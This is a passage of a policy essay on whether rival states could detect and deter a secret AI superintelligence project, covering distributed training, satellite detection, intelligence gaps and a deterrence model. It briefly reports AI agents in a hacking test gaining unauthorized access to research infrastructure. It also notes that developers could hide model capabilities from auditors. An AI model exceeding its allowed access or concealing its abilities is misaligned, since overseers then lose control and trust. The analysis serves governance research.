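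In simulations of larger models, Charles and colleagues estimated that ordinary training of a 405-billion-weight model would need connections of 324 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. If the sites exchanged updates only every 300 steps, 13 gigabits per second would be enough, and at 0.7 gigabits per second the chips would still compute half the time.

### The largest runs so far

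Most of the large public experiments come from small companies that pool other people's chips over the internet. Google has also tested the approach between its own data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet links between data centers can more or less provide.

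| Run | Weights | Participants | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 at once | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | 4 regions | Not stated |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | 63% of the output of a centralized system per unit of compute |

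Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the finished model got 67.1% of the questions right, compared with 65.6% for Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. Covenant-72B did worse than Meta's model on several other tests, but it had trained on only about half as much text.

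Pluralis-8B used a different method, which Avraham and colleagues designed for consumer graphics cards too small to hold a whole model. They divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each participant one stage. Participants had to pass intermediate results between stages for every batch, so the team compressed those results about a hundredfold.

All these runs used far less compute than frontier models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or small chunk of text. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about $5\times10^{23}$ operations. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about a thousand times as many. Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued,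 internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubted this would happen this decade. It expected the technical problems to be solvable but thought volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough chips.

### Company campuses and volunteer networks

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by volunteers from training by large companies that link their own clusters. The companies have far more compute. Google split Gemini 2.5's training across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

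Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger system, with 23 sites in the eastern United States drawing 10 gigawatts in total. A 4,800-kilometer ring of dedicated fiber with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable would connect them. The sites would take about five seconds to process each batch and less than a quarter of a second to exchange gradients, so they could synchronize after every step without DiLoCo. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

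A system like this would do little to hide a project. Its smallest site would use 300 MW, 30 times the power draw at which satellites reliably detect data centers. Companies would build it because no single place can supply enough electricity, and Epoch AI expects them to prefer one big campus wherever they can get the power.

A secret government project could buy or make chips in bulk, as a company can, so the chip shortage that Epoch expects to hold back volunteers would be less of an obstacle. It could also use ordinary connections and small sites, as the volunteers do. Google's four-region test is probably the closest public precedent, although the model was small and Google had no reason to conceal the buildings.

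### Reinforcement learning and AI agents

Some AI work needs less communication than pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program scores the results. The chips then adjust the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

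Generating the attempts mostly means running the model. A site must occasionally download new weights, but it sends back only text and does not need to communicate with the other sites generating attempts. It can also use weights a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect relied on this for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-weight model. According to Epoch AI, generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the weights. If a 100 MW project had the same ratio, 80 MW could go almost anywhere, and only the remaining 20 MW would need fast connections or a method like DiLoCo. However, INTELLECT-2 is the largest public run of this kind, and Prime Intellect trained its larger successor in one place.

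Finished AI agents should be easier to run across many sites than to train that way, because once each site has a copy of the weights, the agents need to exchange only messages and files. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed an inspection method that relies on this difference in data exchange. Inspectors would limit the data entering and leaving a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips could still run a model efficiently but could not take part in distributed training.

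An intelligence recursion would consist partly of such agents, which could work at scattered sites and run small experiments locally. A full-scale training run for the next model would still require the sites to exchange large updates. A project therefore loses less by splitting across sites when more of its progress comes from agents and reinforcement learning.

### Twenty small sites instead of one large one

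The secret project that state A ran in a single building had 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 100 MW. If A divided it into 20 sites, each would draw 5 MW, well below the 10 MW needed for reliable satellite detection. Scher and Thiergart warned that groups of about this size, for example 5,000 chips each, could together carry out a large training run.

If state B has an independent 10% chance of finding each site, its chance of finding at least one is

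$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

On average, however, B finds only two sites, and the chance that it finds ten or more is about one in 140,000. B will probably learn that A has a secret project, but if it finds two sites, it won't know whether they are the whole project or a tenth of it.

The 88% figure assumes that B has a 10% chance of finding each site, which may be too high because thousands of ordinary data centers are about the same size. If the chance were 2% per site, B would have only a 33% chance of finding at least one.

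The sites may also share a disguise. Suppose A's disguise has a 50% chance of working everywhere, and if it fails, B has a 20% chance of finding each site. B still finds two sites on average, but its chance of finding at least one falls to 49%. Shared features can also help B, since a common supplier's delivery records might expose a dozen sites at once.

Splitting is less useful for a project at today's frontier. Matching the power of Colossus 2 in Memphis would take about 250 sites of 5 MW. Even if B had a 1% chance of finding each site, it would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Training across that many sites would also take nearly three times as much compute as training at one site, by Epoch's extrapolation. A would have to build still more sites or accept a much longer run, which would give B more time to look.

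### How dispersal weakens sabotage

In ordinary synchronized training, losing one site stops the whole run until the operators reorganize it. Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed their system to avoid this. Each group of chips sends its updates to a central synchronizer, which merges whatever has arrived and continues without the rest. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the system with eight groups did 88% of the useful work it could have done without failures, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed sections. In Google's tests, training continued after entire groups disappeared, and those groups rejoined when they came back online. The designers had hardware faults in mind, but bombing a site would affect the run in much the same way.

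If B finds and destroys two of A's 20 sites at the start of September, when A has 90 days of work left, the other 18 sites will finish in 100 days. B will have risked a war to delay A by ten days. If all the work were in a single building, destroying it would stop the work until A could replace the building. B would have to destroy 14 of the 20 sites to delay A by six months, the delay used in Delaney's estimate of whether MAIM holds. It would almost certainly not have found that many, and it might be tempted to attack buildings it only suspected.

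The attack could still lead A to stop. A would know that B had discovered part of the project but not how much more B had found, and might fear what B would do next. That would be deterrence by punishment, though, and MAIM relies mainly on denial.

### What stays exposed

Sites that train one model together share software, and a saboteur might damage the whole run by attacking that software, without finding any of the buildings. Google's synchronizer holds the master copy of the weights. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, and a program called a validator chose which updates to use. Pluralis-8B had a single gatekeeper that admitted new machines.

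Developers have begun to build defenses, partly because volunteers may be careless or dishonest. Covenant-72B's validator tested whether a sample of updates improved the model, and the system scaled updates so that no single participant could dominate the average. Operators can also restore a damaged run from a saved copy. Even so, a cyberattack could affect all 20 sites at once, which a missile could not. If A's cyber defenses became too strong to break, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests they might, B would have no decisive physical attack to fall back on because the sites are dispersed.

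DiLoCo also requires a full copy of the model at every site, so a spy who wants to steal the weights or measure the model's capabilities can target the least secure of 20 buildings.

Network traffic between the sites is another possible clue, since a single building could keep nearly all of its training traffic inside. If a trillion-weight model exchanges uncompressed updates every 5,000 seconds, each site has to send an average of 3.2 gigabits per second. With Covenant-72B's compression, the average drops to about 44 megabits per second, less than a typical home connection can upload. Encryption would hide the contents but not the timing, and someone monitoring the cables might notice 20 sites all sending data at regular intervals. A could blur the pattern by sending fragments continuously, and most of the cables would be on its own territory, where a rival would have more trouble monitoring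 them. Dedicated fiber would keep the traffic off public networks, but workers would have to bury it, probably along major roads, where people could see them digging.

Splitting a project doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and may increase it. Scher and Thiergart therefore favor tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers. But without an agreement that gives inspectors access, B has only its own intelligence on A's purchases, which A can spread among many buyers or avoid by making the chips domestically.

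*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts large, scattered collections of chips among the things inspectors would have to rule out. Besides technical devices, it proposes whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These need little or no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Twenty sites need more technicians and guards than one, and any of these workers might reveal a location. But most would know about only their own building, and might believe it ran an ordinary cloud service. B would gain much more by recruiting one of the few engineers who know where all the updates go.

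## Progress and purpose that cannot be seen from outside

Suppose state B recruits an engineer who gives it the address of every building in state A's project. B now knows that the project exists and where it is. It still has to find out what A is using the chips for, how far the work has got and how much time is left, and satellite images show none of this.

In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold gave four reasons to expect states to get these things wrong. One is that they would count the wrong things. Chips, data centers and computing power are the easiest parts of an AI program to observe, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and ways of learning more from the same data, which a developer can improve without buying more chips.

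Speed is another problem. Arnold expects progress to come in spurts, so a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before rivals clearly understood it. As an extreme case, he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a takeoff to superintelligence that lasts minutes, hours or days.

The work is also spread over many organizations. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States and several more in Europe. A state that cares only about the largest training runs can ignore most of these laboratories, because few companies own enough chips for such runs. But a small laboratory can discover a method that a large one later uses.

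Finally, a state that wants to know more has to spy, and spying can itself provoke the rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they reply to Arnold that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. However, it doesn't give B any more information about A's program, and the threat of sabotage deters A only if A expects B to know what A is doing.

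### Better algorithms and the surprise of DeepSeek-R1

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much developers can gain without extra hardware. They trained small models using the publicly known methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the compute. The gains may differ at the frontier, since even Covenant-72B used about 50,000 times as much compute as the largest experiment.

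Researchers can also find new methods on very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight such chips draw roughly 8 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

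Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations show their full value only in large training runs. B therefore has a better chance of noticing the large runs that test an idea than the work that produced it. But B would see only that A was running something large, not which method A was testing.

The best-known surprise of this kind came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* recounts that the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on January 27.

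American officials seem to have been unprepared for DeepSeek. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told some of them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* notes that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. Intelligence agencies may have known more than they could say in public. But Tim Fist testified to the House science committee that the first American reaction had relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of what its model could do.

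Eight months after DeepSeek released R1, outsiders still disagreed about its total cost by a factor of ten or more. Some commentators suspected from the start that the company had used more money and computing power than it admitted, according to *DeepSeek*, a discussion among fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations. DeepSeek did not publish a figure for training R1 until September 2025, when it gave $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* adds that outside estimates for the base model ranged from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

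DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. These chips would draw about half a megawatt, a twentieth of what a data center must draw for satellites to detect it reliably. The base model and the earlier experiments needed more compute, but nobody could have predicted R1's abilities from the size of the building where DeepSeek trained it.

However, DeepSeek had published research papers and offered its chatbot to the public, so the surprise came at least partly from inattention. A government that had tested the earlier models carefully might have seen R1 coming. A secret state project would give rivals no papers or chatbot to examine.

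### Models that outsiders cannot test

Even companies that sell their models keep some of them back. Most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, but the company keeps the family tree secret, so the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* could offer only a best guess at it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a chart that included unreleased Anthropic models under labels such as "Model 4", but could share almost none of the data behind it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) tried to identify the models from the dates and scores.

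OpenAI gave outsiders a rare look at its internal progress on November 22, 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a test set, takes the negative logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

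$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th correct token. Lower values are better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

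In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Outsiders could measure this acceleration only nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish. Pachocki acknowledged that the data showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's curve twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

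In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that reading, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research and then scaled up, all within a few months. Public remarks like this could have led an attentive rival to expect a jump, but the rival could not have measured it.

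Testing the released models might not have revealed the break either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indices of overall capability show no such change of pace. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but adds that OpenAI admits its test data were limited.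 B could therefore steal a rival's loss record and still struggle to interpret it.

### The cost of old information

Intelligence takes time to collect, and a rival keeps working in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If capability doubles every $T$ months, an estimate that is $d$ months old is too low by a factor of

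$$2^{d/T}.$$

For an estimate six months old, that is $2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$.

| Age of the estimate | Too low by a factor of | A reported horizon of 20 hours is now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 24 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 63 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | About 200 hours |

B can correct for the delay as long as A's pace stays the same. But suppose A's doubling time has dropped to two months without B knowing. A's models improve eightfold in six months, while B multiplies its old estimate by 3.2 and gets a result that is too low by a factor of 2.5. An intelligence recursion would be this kind of change in pace.

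In the example where A starts a secret project in January and B has to decide by the start of September, six-month-old information would show B the project as it was in early March. B would have to recognize the danger from what the project looked like after only two months.

Outside estimates can also be too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from public tests with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's rate of doubling, a factor of 33 amounts to about 18 months of progress, so choosing the wrong measure can cause a larger error than using a year-old report. A rival that relied on the extrapolation would think these companies were much closer to automating research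 than they are, and might raise a false alarm.

### Training models or serving customers

Even if B knew exactly how capable A's models were, it would still have to work out what each site was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that run consumer services. Arnold doubts that the United States or China could do this accurately and in time.

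Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder to draw because generating attempts at problems means running the model, just as a chatbot service does. In a project with INTELLECT-2's four-to-one ratio of generation to training, 80% of the compute would look like it was serving customers. B can confirm that A has a popular chatbot, but can't learn from this which buildings are used to serve the public and which are used to improve the next model.

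*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that a dangerous capability requiring a large pretraining run gives rivals a relatively easy target for sabotage, but they may get no early warning if a small amount of further training on an existing model is enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that further training alone is already enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

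A could also change what a site is used for. Larsen and colleagues note that a company that had agreed to use less of its compute for research could later shift compute back to research, causing a spike in progress. The chips would stay where they were, so B's satellite images would look much the same before and after the switch.

### Why an intelligence recursion is hard to recognize

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish an intelligence recursion from today's research, in which people use AI as an assistant. The distinction is clear, but a project can move gradually from assisted research to a recursion. Engineers first let AI write the code, then run the experiments, and later choose which experiments to run. The project crosses the red line when the last person stops approving the plans, and the building may look the same from outside as it did the week before.

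Outsiders already disagree about how much AI is speeding up research at the leading companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, used standard economic assumptions to infer that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But it is hard to tell from a count of merged code whether people or AI systems decided what to write.

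Changes in the speed of progress are just as ambiguous. The rate at which Anthropic's models improved roughly doubled in late 2025, and many observers credited AI agents that help with development. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may simply have been later than OpenAI to adopt the training used for reasoning models on a large scale. OpenAI's rate had also roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and AI agents were still too weak to help much then.

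In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks AI companies probably measure their own algorithmic progress every few months. He wants them to publish data that would help outsiders judge whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware. Until they do, B would need the companies' internal records to judge this.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold. The comparison supports leaving a line's location vague, but it involves an attack that would be noticed at once, because Americans would see their power grid fail. If A stopped supervising its AI researchers, it would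 know that B might not find out for months.

### Secret programs and deliberate understatement

The companies in these examples publish a good deal about themselves to impress customers and investors, which a secret state program doesn't have. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons of mass destruction programs, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and research needs relatively few chips.

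Researchers might be easier to track than chips. Scher thinks the number who matter to frontier AI is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if dozens of prominent ones suddenly stopped publishing. This advantage may not last, because AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

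A can also divide its staff into compartments, so that each person knows only one part of the work. Suppose 2,000 people work on the project and 20 of them see the results of every training run. If B recruited five people at random, it would have about a 5% chance of reaching at least one of the 20. B would aim for senior staff, but A would guard them most closely. Recruits outside the 20 could tell B everything they knew and still leave it with a false picture.

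A might go further and spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Arnold considers this rational because a state that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged, although discovery would destabilize the relationship.

Even a published measurement can understate progress. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. They expect auditors to catch such a crude trick but warn that subtler versions are likely to exist. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

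A could also hold back its best methods without falsifying anything. If it keeps discovering better algorithms but doesn't use them in a large training run, its newest model will look unremarkable. A could then catch up very quickly by using them.

### How much spies could find out

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about what rivals can learn. They argue that spying on important foreign technology is already the job of intelligence agencies, and that fixing the lax security at AI laboratories would take enough time and effort to put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

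Arnold agrees that American laboratories have poor security, and thinks China can learn about its rival's programs more easily. Although leading Chinese firms increasingly release open models that anyone can study, Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. The movement of staff also favors China. Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the researchers behind DeepSeek's five published papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of these researchers had returned to China. If the United States learns less about China than China learns about the United States, the threat of sabotage will restrain the United States more.

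AI may help spies break in. dprkay pointed to an OpenAI report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents taking a hacking test gained unauthorized access to the company's research infrastructure. The agents were already running inside OpenAI's test environment, so they had an easier start than a foreign agency would. Even so, a spy who reached the right records that spring could have seen OpenAI's loss falling faster months before the public did. Defenders can use the same kind of AI to find and fix their weaknesses, so the spies' advantage may be temporary.

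Successful spying is also dangerous. Arnold notes that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing the secrets needed to overtake it. A spy who copies a training method lets his own side use it, whereas one who counts missiles doesn't add to his side's arsenal. If A discovers B inside its network, A has good reason to assume theft. The Cold War superpowers tacitly tolerated some spying on each other, but botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation. A would also fix the weakness B had used, so B would see less than before.

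How much B needs to see depends on how long a recursion lasts. In the example, B had to stop A before the recursion began. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence would give B longer. Abecassis has argued that it could take only days to weeks. If $T$ is the time from the start of the recursion to superintelligence, B can stop it only if

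$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{prepare}} < T.$$

B needs three months to prepare. If a recursion took a year, B would have nine months to notice it, and if it took four months, B would have one. If it took three weeks, B would have to start preparing more than two months before there was any recursion to detect. The public took nine months to measure OpenAI's acceleration, and a delay that long would use up all of B's time to notice even a one-year recursion. A good intelligence agency should be faster than the public, but the range "months to years" includes some recursions that B could stop comfortably and others that would finish before it was ready.

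## When the risk of being caught is too low to deter

State A knows that state B can see little of A's project. A's decision to race therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to find the project in time, whether B could then stop it, and how much A would lose.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A can stay out of the race, which is worth zero, or race in secret. Let

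- $d$ be the chance that B detects the project in time to act,
- $s$ the chance that B's sabotage then stops it,
- $V$ what A gains if the project succeeds,
- $C$ what A loses if B stops it,
- $K$ the cost of hiding, which A pays in either case.

B stops the project with probability $ds$, so the average value of racing is

$$(1-ds)V - ds\,C - K.$$

Racing pays when this is above zero, which means

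$$ds < \frac{V-K}{V+C}.$$

Suppose success is worth 10 to A, being stopped is worth −5, and hiding doesn't change either payoff. The limit is then 10/15, or about 0.67. If B has an 80% chance of detecting the project and B's sabotage works 90% of the time, $ds$ is 0.72. Racing is worth −0.8 on average, so A stays out. If the chance of detection is only 50%, $ds$ falls to 0.45 and racing is worth 3.25 on average, so A races.

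B can fail to deter A even when it will probably catch A. When $s$ is 0.9, A races if the chance of detection is below 74%. At 70%, A expects B to find the project but races anyway, because the prize is twice as large as the loss.

Detection also has to come early enough. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could then prevent the attack. If B learns of the project a week too late, A faces no penalty.

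In the model, staying out is worth zero to A, but A may see it as worse than that if it suspects B of racing too. In the payoff tables of *Against racing to AGI*, a state that holds back gets 3 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. Only the order of these numbers is reliable, according to the paper. Still, if suspicion of B lowers the value of staying out by 3, A does better by racing whenever $ds$ is below 13/15, or 0.87, and an 80% chance of detection no longer deters it. The prize would probably shrink as well, since B might finish first, but B's secrecy can still push A into a race, just as A's own secrecy can.

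### How little a caught state may lose

In March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. They reasoned that a state loses its program whether it halts the program itself or a rival destroys it, so halting has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). If so, a state might as well try to build superintelligence despite the threat.

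In the model, this objection means that $C$ is small. If $C$ is 1 instead of 5, the limit rises to 0.91, and A races even when B has an 80% chance of detecting it. Even certain detection would not deter A, because B's sabotage works only 90% of the time.

| Gain ($V$) | Loss if stopped ($C$) | Limit on $ds$ | Chance of detection needed to deter A, if $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.40 | 44% |
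| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 74% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | No chance is high enough |
| 100 | 5 | 0.95 | No chance is high enough |
| 4 | 5 | 0.44 | 49% |

The objection probably overstates how similar the two outcomes are. A state that halts by choice can still use its chips and buildings to serve customers, which it couldn't do if its data centers had burned down. MIRI also notes that the threats include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would raise $C$.

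The escalation ladder tends to keep $C$ low because it starts with mild disruption. A could plan to race until B objected and then stop, having lost only a few weeks of training. Starting gently makes war less likely, but it also reduces what A risks losing in a secret attempt.

The size of the prize, $V$, depends largely on what a government believes. MIRI calls the gains from superintelligence amorphous, since they could be the difference between dominating everyone and being dominated or destroyed. A government that believed this might set $V$ at 100, and almost no threat limited to its AI program would then deter it.

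There are also reasons to put $V$ lower. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a state with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* adds that an intelligence explosion makes it more likely that nobody stays in control of the result. If such arguments persuaded A's leaders to lower $V$ to 4, a 50% chance of detection would be just enough to deter them. Persuading them could deter A as much as a large improvement in B's spying. In another chapter of the same volume, Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He concedes that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it, because bold claims attract investment.

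### Several rivals watching at once

States other than B may also be watching. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think even a racing state's allies would be gravely concerned, since they too would suffer if it lost control of its AI.

Suppose three rivals each have a 40% chance of detecting A's project in time, and sabotage works 90% of the time once any of them has found it. One rival alone gives a $ds$ of 0.36, which is far too low to deter A. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds the project is

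$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 0.78.$$

That makes $ds$ about 0.71, just above the limit of 0.67, so A stays out.

The three chances are not independent if all the rivals buy the same satellite images, search the same trade records or rely on the same defector. Suppose A's disguise has a 50% chance of fooling everyone, and each rival has an 80% chance of finding the project if the disguise fails. Each rival still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

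$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.2^3) \approx 0.50.$$

$ds$ drops to 0.45 and A races. Ten more rivals with the same methods would make almost no difference, because a disguise that works against one would work against all of them. One rival with a different source, such as an informant inside the project, would help more.

The rivals also need to act on what they find. A country that discovers the project but cannot sabotage it must convince a stronger one to do so, which takes time. Each rival may hope that another will risk retaliation instead. Rivals can also hinder one another. If one rival's hackers are careless, A may notice them and fix the security flaw that the others were secretly using.

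### Why the threat itself rewards hiding

If nobody threatened sabotage, A would have much less reason to hide. In the model, $s$ would be zero and racing would be worth 10 whether or not B was watching, so any money A spent on concealment would be wasted.

Now suppose B's sabotage works 90% of the time, and B has a 95% chance of detecting an open project but only a 50% chance of detecting a hidden one. With $V$ at 10 and $C$ at 5, racing openly is worth −2.8 to A, so B's threat deters it. But the threat also gives A a reason to race in secret, which is worth 3.25 before the cost of hiding. A would be willing to spend nearly a third of the prize on concealment.

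Mueller's chapter explains why even a state with no plans for a breakout might hide its AI. He considers three ways to avert an attack on AI development: protecting it, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. Protection includes active defenses, hardened buildings and spare capacity, as well as concealment and deception, which keep an attacker from aiming accurately.

Retaliation is harder to rely on than concealment, which doesn't require the defender to identify the attacker or make a credible threat. If the attack is subtle enough, the victim may not be able to prove who did it. Threatening to wreck the attacker's AI industry might not work either, since a state that is losing the race may be happy to sacrifice its own industry to damage a stronger rival's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen.

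Both honest and dishonest states have reason to hide, so B can't infer much from A's secrecy. A may be planning a breakout, or it may only be afraid of sabotage. An attack can also drive a program out of sight, as happened in Iraq after 1981. Some of MAIM's critics recommend concealment for defensive reasons. Mazarr includes "hiding, concealing and dispersing" AI infrastructure in his plan to make the United States resilient. Wildeford and Delaney describe a riskier strategy in which the United States would deliberately make its progress hard to judge and threaten massive retaliation for any attack.

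A government that took this advice would leave its rivals less able to tell whether it was racing. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival. He also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because its AI industry is large, highly redundant and mostly privately owned.

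### Sabotage capabilities that B cannot show

A decides whether to race using its own estimate of $s$, which may be wrong. Suppose B's sabotage would work 90% of the time but A thinks it would work only half the time. With an 80% chance of detection, A calculates a $ds$ of 0.40 and races. The true $ds$ is 0.72, so B will probably detect and sabotage the project. Racing wasn't worth the risk, but A wasn't deterred because it underestimated B's ability to sabotage.

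B could try to solve this by showing A what it can do, but some weapons stop working once the target knows about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. For example, a cyberattack that exploits a flaw in North Korea's missiles may not work if North Korea learns about it, because North Korea can fix the flaw. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. The Soviets responded after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States took years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost.

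A state with such a weapon has three basic options, none of them good. If it keeps the weapon secret, the weapon deters nobody, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the Soviets had not yet announced. If it describes the weapon without proof, the rival may dismiss the claim as a bluff. If it demonstrates the weapon, the rival can develop a countermeasure.

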